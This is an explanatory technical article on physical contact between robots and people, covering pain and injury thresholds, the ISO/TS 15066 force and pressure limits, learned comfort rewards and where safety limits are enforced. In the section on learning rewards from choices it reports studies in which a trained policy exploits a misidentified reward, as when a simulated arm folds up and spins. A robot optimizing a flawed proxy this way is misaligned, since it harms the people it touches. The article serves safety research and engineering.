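# Hard safety limits and learned comfort preferences in physical human-robot contact

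## Limits, comfort and learned rewards in robot contact

Physical human-robot contact is touch between a robot and a person, intended or not. A robot that dresses, bathes, feeds or lifts someone has to touch that person to do its job, and a factory arm that shares a bench with workers may bump into one. Hard safety limits and comfort preferences both govern how hard such robots press. Engineers or standards bodies fix hard safety limits in advance as numbers, for instance a maximum force on the forearm in newtons (one newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram apple), and a robot should not exceed them to gain speed or comfort. Comfort preferences differ from person to person, so the robot has to learn them, often by fitting a numerical score to people's reactions and choosing the behaviour with the highest score.

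Hard safety limits and learned comfort preferences can conflict. A robot that maximizes a learned comfort score will tend toward whatever scores highly, including forces that nobody tried when giving the feedback. How well a limit protects the person therefore depends at least as much on where in the system it is applied as on its value.

### Injury, pain, discomfort and preference

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask whether safety means only preventing injury or also avoiding pain and discomfort. The two definitions lead to very different numerical limits.

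Injury is damage to tissue, such as a bruise or an abrasion. Pain onset is the load at which a feeling of pressure turns into pain. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, measured the gap between the two in 40 healthy men in their twenties. They pressed a probe slowly against 29 points on the body, noted the load at pain onset, and kept pressing until the man could bear no more. Average onset forces ran from about 24 N at the most sensitive point to 107 N at the least sensitive, while the averages for maximum bearable pain ran from 90 N to 430 N. Even at maximum bearable pain, only a few men bruised, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), an earlier collision study of 90 men, had assumed that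 pain comes before mild injury. The 2022 results fit that assumption, at least for young men in good health. ISO, the international standards body, bases its limits for robots near workers on pain onset.

This ordering can fail when contact is prolonged or repeated, or when the person is ill. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) reports that steady pressure at half the pain-onset level becomes painful after a few minutes, and that two or three repeated measurements at one spot have left bruises and abrasions. It adds that disease can change how a patient perceives pain. Someone with little feeling in a leg may be injured without any warning.

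Discomfort normally starts below pain, at a level that varies from person to person. Yandell, Ziemnicki and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing the comfort limits of forces*, fitted ten healthy adults with the sleeves and harness of an exosuit, a soft wearable robot, and pulled on them with a force that increased in steps. Participants pressed an off-switch when they reached a force they did not want to exceed. On the shoulders, one participant's typical limit was 260 N and another's was 1,181 N. The group averages rose by 20 to 35 per cent over four sessions, depending on the body part, as people got used to the pull, so a comfort threshold from the first session would have been out of date by the fourth.

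People can prefer one touch to another even when neither hurts. A person being bathed by a robot may like a firm stroke better than a very light one, so the score for a touch can rise with force before it falls, which a single force threshold cannot represent.

The exosuit wearers tolerated several hundred newtons, while the men under the probe felt pain at around 100 N or less. Contact area probably explains much of the difference, because a harness spreads its load over far more skin than a probe does, which lowers the pressure. A force of 35 N applied through a sponge that touches 10 cm² of skin produces 3.5 N/cm², far below the lowest average pain-onset pressure that Han and colleagues found (22 N/cm²). The same force applied through a hard edge of 0.25 cm² produces 140 N/cm², which is above their highest average (113 N/cm²). For this reason, they used a small hard probe to find pressure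 thresholds and a broad soft one to find force thresholds.

A robot that touches people needs limits on both contact force and pressure, and one force sensor at the wrist cannot check both. Bessler and colleagues point out that pressure is highest along the edges of cuffs and over bony spots, and that a net force reading misses those peaks.

### Learning a reward from choices

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the robot observes a state s (such as its joint angles and the force at its hand), takes an action a, and receives a reward r, a single number. The policy π is the rule that picks actions from states. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, a number just below one, makes later rewards count a little less. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state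 to the next make up a Markov decision process. This framework takes the reward as given. The rules of a board game supply one, but nobody has a formula for how comfortable a robot's wipe feels.

People can usually say which of two wipes they liked better, though, and the Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it from a simple assumption: every item has a hidden strength p above zero, and a judge prefers item B to item A with probability p(B) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may then take any value, gives

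P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

For a whole movement, r is the sum of the rewards at its steps. If the two scores are equal, the model gives each movement a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If B scores one point higher, its chance is 73 per cent, and if it scores three points higher, 95 per cent. To learn the reward, a program searches for the function, typically a neural network, that makes the recorded choices most probable.

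The formula uses only the difference between the two movements' scores. Adding ten points to both changes no prediction, so the fitted reward has no natural zero and no threshold where pleasant contact becomes harmful. Because a movement's score is a sum, a long stretch of agreeable contact can also outweigh one painful instant. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes people's choices between movements as ambiguous and noisy in practice. For example, one person may pick a wipe for its speed and another may pick it for its softness, but both give the same answer.

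A worse problem is that a learned reward can predict unseen choices well and still produce bad behaviour when a robot maximizes it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification. In one of their simulations, an arm had to bring its tip to a target. They fitted a reward to over 52,000 comparisons generated from a known true reward, and it picked the better movement in 96.6 per cent of test pairs. The policy trained on the fitted reward reached the target in 10 per cent of trials, against 83 per cent for a policy trained on the true one. The arm had folded itself up and was spinning. In a simulated feeding task, the fitted reward favoured taking the spoon behind the person's head. Optimization carried the robot into states that the comparisons had hardly covered, where the fitted reward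 was unreliable.

The same problem arises with contact force. If every comparison came from touches below 30 N, the reward at 80 N is an extrapolation, and high accuracy on gentle touches is not evidence that it is correct.

### Five places for a limit

When a robot has a learned reward and a force limit, engineers can add the limit to the reward as a penalty, make it a constraint in the training problem, or enforce it with a safety filter between the policy and the motors. They can also use it to restrict the behaviours the robot may choose from, or include it in a priority order among control goals.

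A designer can penalize exceeding a limit by replacing the reward r with r − β × (excess over the limit), where the excess is zero within the limit and β sets the penalty per unit of excess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, warns that such penalties rarely guarantee anything. For example, a learner that is penalized 100 for a collision may still collide if it expects to gain more than that from other rewards.

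In a hypothetical example, a robot wipes a person's back with a sponge, and its learned reward for pressing with F newtons is 2F − 0.02F². The slope of this curve is 2 − 0.04F, which reaches zero at 50 N, so without a penalty the robot presses with 50 N. The safety limit is 35 N. The slope there is still 0.6, so one more newton would add about 0.6 to the reward. A penalty of 0.6 for each newton above the limit cancels that gain and keeps the force at 35 N. With a smaller penalty, the robot exceeds the limit; at 0.3 per newton, it presses with 42.5 N.

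If the learner mistakenly estimates the first coefficient as 3 instead of 2, the slope at the limit becomes 1.6. This exceeds the old penalty of 0.6, so the force increases until 3 − 0.04F falls to 0.6, at 60 N. A constraint instead limits the choice to forces of at most 35 N. Both reward curves are still rising at 35 N, so the highest-reward allowed force is 35 N with either coefficient.

| Learned reward | No limit | Penalty of 0.6 per newton above 35 N | Constraint: at most 35 N |
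|---|---|---|---|
| 2F − 0.02F² (correct) | 50 N | 35 N | 35 N |
| 3F − 0.02F² (overestimated) | 75 N | 60 N | 35 N |

The 0.6 in the example is a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable reward would grow if someone relaxed the limit slightly. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) gives the matching rule for one penalty-based training method, whose penalized problem is equivalent to the constrained one if the penalty factor exceeds the largest multiplier. But the multiplier depends on the learned reward, which the designer has reason to doubt.

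A very large penalty would work in the wiping example, where 5 per newton is large enough for both curves. In real training, however, *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained training, notes that large penalty coefficients make the learning signal noisier and can leave the robot overly cautious. Smooth penalties, such as one that grows with the square of the excess, typically enforce the limit exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity. With the correct reward and a penalty of 0.1 × (F − 35)², the wiping robot settles at 37.5 N, and with a coefficient ten times larger it settles at 35.3 N, both above the 35 N limit.

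The constraint also has a weakness, because it depends on an accurate measurement. If the force sensor reads 10 per cent low, a robot that holds the reading at 35 N is pressing with about 39 N. Engineers can test a sensor against a known weight, but they have no such test for how a person prefers to be wiped.

### Constrained training, and what an average allows

The standard form of such a training problem is the constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a Markov decision process with added cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ and a limit dᵢ for each. The expected total cost of a policy is J_Cᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], computed like the total reward but kept separate from it. A policy is admissible if J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i, and the task is to find the admissible policy with the highest reward. For a robot in contact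 with a person, the cost might be the measured force, or the number of newtons above the limit.

One common way to solve the problem is to learn the multiplier along with the policy. The multiplier rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while the cost is below it. In the wiping example, the multiplier would settle at 0.6 for the correct reward and at 1.6 for the overestimated one, so the method corrects the fault that made the fixed penalty fail. This correction happens over the course of training, however, and *FAITH* (2026), a paper on safety filters for learning robots, observes that safety and performance still compete during optimization, so an update that improves one can worsen the other.

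Achiam and colleagues built an algorithm that aims to keep every intermediate policy close to its cost limits. They prove that a single update can overshoot a limit by at most √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)², where δ is the permitted size of the update and ε is the largest expected cost difference, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400 times ε. The algorithm successfully enforced the constraints in their simulated walking tasks, performing much better than the worst case, but the bound is too loose to show on its own that a robot arm is safe for a person lying under it.

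Even perfect training would leave a deeper gap, because the constraint applies only to the expected force. If 99 contacts press with 5 N and one presses with 505 N, the average is 10 N, well within an average limit of 35 N. A slip or a sudden movement by the person can cause the 505 N contact even if the reward does not favour it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about temperature limits in chemical plants, where the formulation gives statistical guarantees but does not prohibit individual violations.

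Changing the cost function solves only part of the problem. With a cost of 1 for each contact above 35 N, the average cost is the violation rate, here 1 per cent, but a contact of 36 N counts the same as one of 505 N. If the cost is instead the force in excess of the limit, the average is 4.7 N, which could mean that one person took a heavy blow or that everyone took a slight one. Requiring an average excess of zero would in theory rule out every breach, because the excess is never negative and so averages zero only if it is zero for every contact. But training uses a finite sample, and a policy that breaks the limit in 1 per cent of contacts, independently each time, has a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred test contacts without a breach.

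Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list the expected-cost constraint alongside two others. A pointwise constraint must hold at every time step. A chance constraint requires the robot to stay within the limit for the whole run with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent. Limits on how hard a robot may press a person are meant to be pointwise, so there is good reason to ask which of the three constraints the designers enforced when a robot is said to respect such a limit.

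### Filters that check each command

A safety filter, or shield, checks each command from the policy at run time. It passes the command on if the robot will stay within the limit, and otherwise changes the command. The filter never uses the learned reward, so an error in the reward cannot make the filter less strict.

Many filters rely on a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that a command must meet:

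ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe region h may fall fast. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe region and always obeys the condition never leaves it, provided that the model behind the calculation is right.

If h = 35 − F and α(h) = 2h for the wiping robot, the condition limits the rise in force to 2 × (35 − F) newtons per second. That limit is 40 N per second when the robot presses with 15 N, 10 N per second at 30 N, and zero at 35 N. If sponge and skin together push back with one newton for each millimetre of travel, the same figures are speed limits in millimetres per second. If the policy then commands 25 mm per second toward the skin, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 15 N and cuts it to 10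 mm per second at 30 N. Ames and colleagues solve a small optimization problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the policy's original one.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. Suppose the person leans toward the robot at 10 mm per second, a movement that the filter's model does not include. The force then passes 35 N and can settle at 40 N, where the condition makes the robot retreat at 10 mm per second, cancelling the person's motion. This breaches the limit by a bounded amount, and Ames and colleagues consider the pull back toward the safe region a practical advantage of the method. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots that learn to work in contact, lists the need for a reasonably accurate model among the main weaknesses of barrier functions. Force limits are also difficult because a motor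 produces torque, torque changes acceleration, and the contact force changes only once the arm has moved. The calculation therefore has to look further ahead than the one above, which assumed that the robot could set its speed at will.

### Restricted behaviours and priority orders

A designer can also remove the dangerous options before the robot chooses. Zhang and colleagues describe policies that select from a library of safe trajectories, and others whose output is a movement of bounded size. The learned reward then only ranks the options that remain. If the wiping robot has three strokes, at 10, 20 and 30 N, it picks 30 N under both the correct reward and the overestimated one. The drawback is that so few options can't match every preference, so a person who would most enjoy 34 N cannot have it. Each stroke has also been checked only under the conditions at the time. A stroke that presses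 with 30 N on a person lying still may press harder on one who arches their back.

The remaining place for a limit is in a priority order, which matters when a robot touches someone at several points at once. An arm that reaches across a patient in bed may rest on the chest and the forearm together, and easing one contact can load the other. If a filter enforces a separate limit for each contact, there may be no command that satisfies both. A priority order settles such conflicts in advance. The controller meets the first goal, then pursues the second with whatever freedom of movement is left, and so on. *PrioriTouch* (2025), a system for robot arms that give care, sets a comfort threshold below the pain limit for each part of the body and ranks the body parts to decide which threshold takes priority when the arm exceeds more than one. In such an order, a force limit overrides every goal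 ranked below it, including the quality of the wipe, but gives way to any goal ranked above it.

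## The ISO force and pressure limits for robots that touch workers

Each of these methods needs a numerical limit to enforce. For robots that work beside people in factories, the limit usually comes from a table of force and pressure limits that ISO published in 2016. The table is for power and force limiting, a mode of operation in which a moving robot may touch a worker as long as the contact stays within the limits.

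Some of the limits came from tests on volunteers and others from a search of older literature. Newer tests suggest that most people would feel pain below several of the force limits.

### Where the numbers come from

Work on the limits began with Germany's accident insurers, whose umbrella organisation is DGUV. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the insurers' research institute searched literature and databases for injury data, drew up initial limits on impact force, clamping force and pressure, and issued them in 2009 as a recommendation for workplaces with collaborative robots. A later DGUV project with the University of Mainz mapped pain thresholds over the body. The Mainz researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body, slowly pressing a metal block with a 14 mm by 14 mm face into the skin until it began to hurt.

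In February 2016 ISO combined the two lines of work in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that supplemented its robot safety standard. Zanella and colleagues credit the Mainz study with both the force and the pressure limits, but Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, trace only the pressure limits to it. They write that the force limits for blunt contact are estimates from the literature and that ISO treats them as preliminary. A DGUV report on later tests agrees and adds that nobody had verified those limits in experiments on people.

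Behrens and colleagues also note that the pressure limits correspond to the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, which means three-quarters of the people tested felt pain at or below the limits. "Pain onset" in the standard therefore means the pressure at which a fairly tolerant person starts to feel pain.

The Mainz tests covered only quasi-static contact, meaning slow or sustained contact that presses or traps the body part. A collision usually starts with transient contact, a short impact in which the struck part can move away. Tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one, so ISO set the limits for contacts shorter than half a second at twice the quasi-static values, except on the face and skull, where the limits stay the same.

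| Body region | Quasi-static force limit | Transient force limit | Stiffness of the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm |
| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm |

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the quasi-static limits for the hand and face. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for companies that install such robots, gives the stiffness values. The forearm and abdomen limits follow from speeds that Zanella and colleagues calculated using the standard's values.

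A contact must meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. A pressure limit alone would not be enough because, as DGUV's guide explains, a large padded surface can exert negligible pressure and still strain deeper tissue or knock the person over.

### From a force to a speed

In a collision, most of the force builds up before a robot can react, so designers need to work out in advance how fast the robot may move. ISO/TS 15066 provides a model for this, made of two masses and a spring. The first mass, m_R, is the robot's effective mass, the share of its mass that takes part in an impact in a given direction. The second, m_H, is the effective mass of the body part. The spring between them, with stiffness k, represents skin and flesh. For a robot moving at speed v and a person at rest, Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit as follows.

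The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, v\*. Momentum does not change, so

m_R · v = (m_R + m_H) · v\*.

At that moment the masses have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it, and the spring holds the difference:

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v\*² = ½ · [m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)] · v².

A spring that pushes back with force F stores the energy F² / (2k). The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, so it stays within F_max if the stored energy stays within F_max² / (2k). Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives

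v_max = F_max · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H) / √k.

Equation 2 in the original contains a misprint. Its last expression multiplies the mass term by the maximum spring energy, U, instead of by √(2U), so the printed expression does not have the units of a speed.

The formula does not depend on whether the robot and the hand bounce apart afterwards. ISO derived it by assuming a fully inelastic collision, one with no bounce, and *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) argues that this assumption is one reason the speed limit is too strict. Zanella and colleagues' opposing view is more convincing, because any bounce comes after the force has peaked at the moment of greatest compression, so it cannot change the limit. Unlike an ideal spring, real tissue stiffens as it compresses and absorbs some energy, but Behrens and colleagues report that the spring model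 still estimates peak forces well.

### A free hand and a trapped hand

For the hand, ISO/TS 15066 gives k = 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m) and m_H = 0.6 kg. Suppose that a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a hand that is free to move. The transient limit of 280 N applies, and

v_max = 280 × √(1/10 + 1/0.6) / √75,000 ≈ 1.36 m/s,

which is a brisk walking pace.

Now suppose that the hand is lying on a table and the robot comes down on it. The hand cannot recoil, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy object and the term 1/m_H drops out. With the quasi-static limit of 140 N,

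v_max = 140 × √(1/10) / √75,000 ≈ 0.16 m/s.

The limit has fallen by a factor of more than eight. Halving the permitted force lowers it by a factor of 2, and the loss of recoil lowers it by a further factor of 4.2.

The speed limit therefore depends heavily on how a designer treats a trapped hand, and the sources differ. According to Zanella and colleagues, the standard accounts for trapping only by lowering the force limit, while its formula still assumes that the hand can recoil. That gives 0.68 m/s. They recommend removing the recoil as well, which gives the 0.16 m/s above. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) instead allows 280 N on a trapped hand for the first half second and 140 N after that. DGUV's guide also allows the peak during clamping to reach the short-term limit. The speed limit is then 0.32 m/s, provided that the robot reduces its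 force in time.

| Assumption about the hand | Force limit | Speed limit | Peak force if the hand is in fact trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 280 N | 1.36 m/s | about 1,180 N |
| Trapped, but recoil left in the formula | 140 N | 0.68 m/s | about 590 N |
| Trapped, short peak allowed | 280 N | 0.32 m/s | 280 N |
| Trapped, no peak allowed | 140 N | 0.16 m/s | 140 N |

The second row is hard to defend because a robot moving at 0.68 m/s would reach about twice even the transient limit on a trapped hand. The choice between 0.16 and 0.32 m/s is less clear and depends on whether the robot can reliably detect the contact and release the hand within half a second.

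Soft covers can raise these speeds. A cover and the flesh it presses against act as two springs in series, so a cover as stiff as the hand would halve the combined stiffness and raise the speed limit by about 40 per cent. In the tests reported in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, predictions for covered robots were more accurate overall when they included the cover's softness.

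### How well anyone knows the masses

Under ISO/TS 15066, a robot's effective mass can be estimated as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. The true value changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues compared this estimate with a detailed calculation for a Franka Panda, a common research arm, in 20 directions at points throughout its workspace. The estimate is 5.5 kg. For a trapped body part, the speed limit based on it is about 55 per cent of the average limit from the detailed calculation. That difference corresponds to a typical effective mass of less than 2 kg.

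The shortcut is therefore usually cautious, but in some postures the true effective mass is larger than the estimate, and the robot may then move faster than is safe. The final draft of ISO's 2025 revision kept the half-mass rule despite these objections, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes.

An error in the robot's effective mass matters most when the body part cannot move. In the hand example, raising that mass from 5 to 20 kg halves the speed limit for a trapped hand, from 0.23 to 0.11 m/s. The limit for a free hand falls only from 1.40 to 1.34 m/s, because the robot pushes the light hand aside either way.

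The effective masses that ISO assigns to body parts tend to be conservative. A man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the standard uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm moves with it. For the thigh, which weighs about 10 kg, it uses 75 kg, the mass of a whole body, on the grounds that a standing person cannot pull the leg back.

Robots lose the most speed when the designer doesn't know which body part they might hit and has to assume it could be the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the Panda may then move at 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if something could trap the head. If it were known that the robot could only hit a freely moving chest, it could average about 1.5 m/s. Cameras that track people could recover much of that speed, but the force limit would then depend on accurate tracking.

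### What newer pain studies found

Behrens and colleagues set out to replace the preliminary limits with measured ones. They tested 112 people of working age at 28 places on the body, leaving out the neck muscle because their physicians thought testing it was too risky. To test slow pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a block or a foam disc into the skin, and the volunteer pressed a switch at the first slight pain. To test impacts, a pendulum struck the volunteer a little faster each time until a blow hurt. The researchers set the pain threshold midway between the last painless blow and the first painful one.

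They then fitted a statistical curve to the thresholds at each place and proposed new limits, again at the 75th percentile, for a workforce that is 70 per cent male. The same curves can be used to estimate how many people would feel pain at the existing ISO limits. The last column below gives that estimate for slow pressing with the 30 mm wide foam disc.

| Place | ISO limits: quasi-static / transient | Proposed limits: pinching / impact | Estimated share in pain at the ISO quasi-static limit |
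|---|---|---|---|
| Palm | 140 / 280 N | 150 / 330 N | 62% of men, 87% of women |
| Forearm muscle | 160 / 320 N | 100 / 170 N | 93% of men, 97% of women |
| Abdomen | 110 / 220 N | 60 / 90 N | 94% of men, 99% of women |
| Jaw muscle | 65 / 65 N | 40 / 70 N | 89% of both |

The existing limits are adequate for the palm, at least by ISO's own 75th-percentile criterion, but on the forearm and abdomen they are far too high to count as pain-onset limits. The percentages for the forearm and abdomen are rough because they come from the upper ends of the fitted curves, where data are sparse, and each curve is based on only about 40 people. The averages support the same conclusion, though. At the abdomen, volunteers felt pain at 43 N on average, well under half the ISO limit.

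Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that blunt injury starts at roughly three times the load at which pain starts. None of their own volunteers suffered even slight skin damage. They ask whether pain onset is too strict a basis for a standard, given how slow it makes robots. Some existing limits, however, leave little margin. In their data, an impact to the abdomen hurt at 65 N on average, less than a third of the ISO transient limit of 220 N. If the factor of three holds for the abdomen, a blow at the limit could bruise an average person. Slow pressing seems less likely to injure, since Han and colleagues bruised only a few men even at the most pain the men could bear.

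The doubling for transient contact is fairly accurate on average. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial of impacts at two places on the body, reports a typical factor of about two. For blunt contact, Behrens and colleagues found that the impact threshold averaged 1.8 times the pinching threshold, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body. A uniform factor of two is therefore too lenient for some parts of the body and stricter than necessary for others.

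The pressure limits have a different problem. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with a control group of 11 people and found much lower pressures. At the abdomen, their 90th percentile was 49 N/cm², compared with 335 N/cm² in the Mainz data. The Mainz figure is also hard to reconcile with that study's own force threshold of 36 N. Soft tissue spreads a load, and a pressure of 335 N/cm² over even one square centimetre would take about 335 N. Park and colleagues used the same kind of block on 90 men and found pressures much closer to the control group's. Eleven people are too few to set a new limit, and both teams had to estimate the pressure at the block's rounded edges, where their sensor film had gaps. Still, two of the three data sets suggest that the Mainz pressures are too high.

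### Differences between people and between surfaces

Pain thresholds vary so much between people that no single limit can match everyone's. At the temple, the average threshold for slow blunt pressure was 48 N, with a standard deviation of 46 N. Thresholds differed consistently between men and women at many places on the body, but not all. For slow blunt pressure on the abdomen, the 75th percentile calculated from the curves is about 62 N for men and 36 N for women. The proposed limit of 60 N is close to the men's value, although the proposal assumes a mixed workforce.

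Each test also covered only one small spot. Behrens and colleagues warn that pain thresholds vary even within small regions, so a limit measured at one point on the forearm may be wrong a few centimetres away.

Zanella and colleagues point out that under a pressure limit, the allowed force and speed are both proportional to the contact area, so doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the allowed speed. This holds only until the force limit applies. With the values that Behrens and colleagues propose for pinching at the abdomen, 50 N/cm² and 60 N, contact reaches the force limit at 1.2 cm², and a larger area allows no more force or speed.

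A larger surface may even cause pain at a lower force. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed three square-faced aluminium blocks, with sides of 7, 14 and 24 mm, against six places on the arms and hands of 11 men. At all six places, the middle block needed the most force before it hurt. Just above the elbow, the average pain thresholds were 20 N for the small block, 64 N for the middle one and 32 N for the large one. After the researchers numbed the skin with a cream, the threshold for the large block rose to 77 N, which suggests that its pain began in the skin.

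The authors have no explanation yet, and 11 men are a small sample. But the middle block has the same dimensions as the one used in Mainz and in most later studies. If the result holds up, the standard test surface is one that people tolerate unusually well, and force thresholds measured with it would be too high for larger hard surfaces. Softness may matter as well as size. The foam disc in the 2022 study was larger than any of the blocks, yet the average force needed to cause pain with it at the same place above the elbow was 59 N.

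### The 2025 revision

In February 2025 ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for building industrial robots into working installations, and moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into it. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the documents clause by clause. The force and pressure values did not change. DGUV says it has submitted the newer measurements to the standards committees for a later revision.

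The legal weight of the values did change. The main text now makes it normative, or mandatory for anyone claiming to follow the standard, to keep contacts within biomechanical limits. The table of values is in Annex M, which is informative, meaning it only offers guidance. In principle, then, a company must respect a limit but could justify a different number. Hartmann and colleagues nevertheless expect the table to carry great weight because the main text refers to it.

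Under a second new duty, the company that installs the robot must measure forces and pressures in the contacts it expects. Its handbook must state the limits, contact areas and effective masses. DGUV's 2017 guide describes the usual instrument, a force sensor on a spring with a layer of rubbery material and a pressure film. The operator lets the robot run into it and compares the peak forces and pressures with the table.

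The guide tells operators to fix the instrument in place even when they test for impacts on a body part that is free to move, so the readings can overstate the force of those impacts. In the spring model, a fixed instrument behaves like a trapped hand, so a 10 kg robot moving at 1.36 m/s would produce a reading of about 1,180 N, whereas the force on a free hand would be 280 N. The springs in the instruments also do not always match the measured stiffness of the body, and DGUV has since published a conversion table for this problem.

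The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and surroundings, can now count as collaborative. This change makes physical sense because an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can exceed the pressure limit when it picks up sheet metal, and the same movement is far more dangerous above a table than in open space.

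### Who the standard leaves out

ISO 10218-2 protects working adults in workplaces that the public cannot enter. ISO explicitly excludes medical uses, healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, service robots that the public can reach, consumer products, and machines that lift or carry people. Robots that bathe, dress or feed someone therefore fall under other rules, though researchers borrow pain data to set limits for these robots, as *PrioriTouch* does for its comfort thresholds.

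Applying the industrial limits to care robots is risky. The limits are based on healthy volunteers, mostly of working age, and Lucas and colleagues cite several studies in which older people felt pain at lower pressures than younger ones. The limits are also meant for collisions and brief clamping, whereas a care robot may press on the same place for minutes at a time. Zanella and colleagues observe that current standards barely address sustained contact and that existing collision measures cannot capture its risks.

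## Assistive Gym: comfort as a reward, and a learned reward that failed

Researchers often train care robots in simulation first, where mistakes hurt nobody. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator for this training, with a hand-written comfort score in its reward. Tien and colleagues later used two of its tasks to test rewards learned from comparisons instead. The learned rewards ordered more than 90 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, but the robot trained on them to feed a person failed two times in five, and the one trained to scratch an itch almost never succeeded.

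### A price on force

Assistive Gym has six tasks: scratching an itch on the arm, washing an arm in bed, feeding with a spoon, giving a drink, pulling the sleeve of a hospital gown up an arm, and lifting an arm that hangs off the bed. Four commercial robots can attempt them. The simulated person is a man or woman of average build who has a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion. Each trial lasts 20 seconds, and the robot chooses a new action ten times a second.

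The reward at each time step has two parts, r(s) = r_R(s) + r_H(s). The task reward r_R pays for progress, such as moving the spoon closer to the mouth. The preference reward r_H subtracts a weighted cost for each thing that a person is likely to dislike:

r_H(s) = −(ω₁C₁(s) + … + ω₇C₇(s)).

Each task uses only the costs that apply to it. Erickson and colleagues offer the following weights as a common baseline for all six tasks.

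| Cost | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fast movement of the robot's hand | 0.25 |
| Force applied away from the target | 0.01 |
| Force above 10 N near the target | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth too fast | 1.0 |
| Force from clothing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

The weights determine how much discomfort the robot can trade for progress. The exact penalty formulas are in the simulator's source code, but suppose that the penalty for high force, before weighting, rises by one for each newton above 10 N. With a weight of 0.05, a robot that presses the scratching tool with 30 N loses 20 × 0.05 = 1 point per time step. At 160 N, the ISO limit for slow contact with the forearm, it loses 7.5 points per step, or 37.5 points in half a second. The best scratching robot averaged about 281 points per trial. A movement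 that pressed with 160 N for half a second and gained 40 points elsewhere would therefore raise the total. A larger weight would increase the penalty, but a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh it, so a weighted sum doesn't rule out any contact.

The simulator's one hard limit is a cap on the strength of every motor, which is separate from the reward. Erickson and colleagues added the cap to make forceful behaviour less likely, and they suggest that better training methods might one day make it unnecessary. The cap limits how hard an arm can push, but it doesn't limit the force of impact when a moving arm hits someone.

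A penalty can fail to prevent a behaviour even when the robot gains no reward from it overall. In the arm-lifting task, the trained robots often lifted the person's arm with the thin edge of the scoop, which concentrated the load and lost them many points. All four robots averaged between −162 and −228 points per trial, and the best succeeded in 8 per cent of trials. Training had not found a better way to lift the arm, and the penalty could only lower the scores of high-pressure attempts.

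### Simulated people with different tastes

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to Assistive Gym that runs on graphics processors and is up to 412 times faster. Its five tasks are scratching, tooth brushing, feeding, bed bathing and arm lifting. Each simulated person has a preferred range of force, a preferred range of speed and a dislike of repeated poking, and the robot earns extra reward for respecting these preferences.

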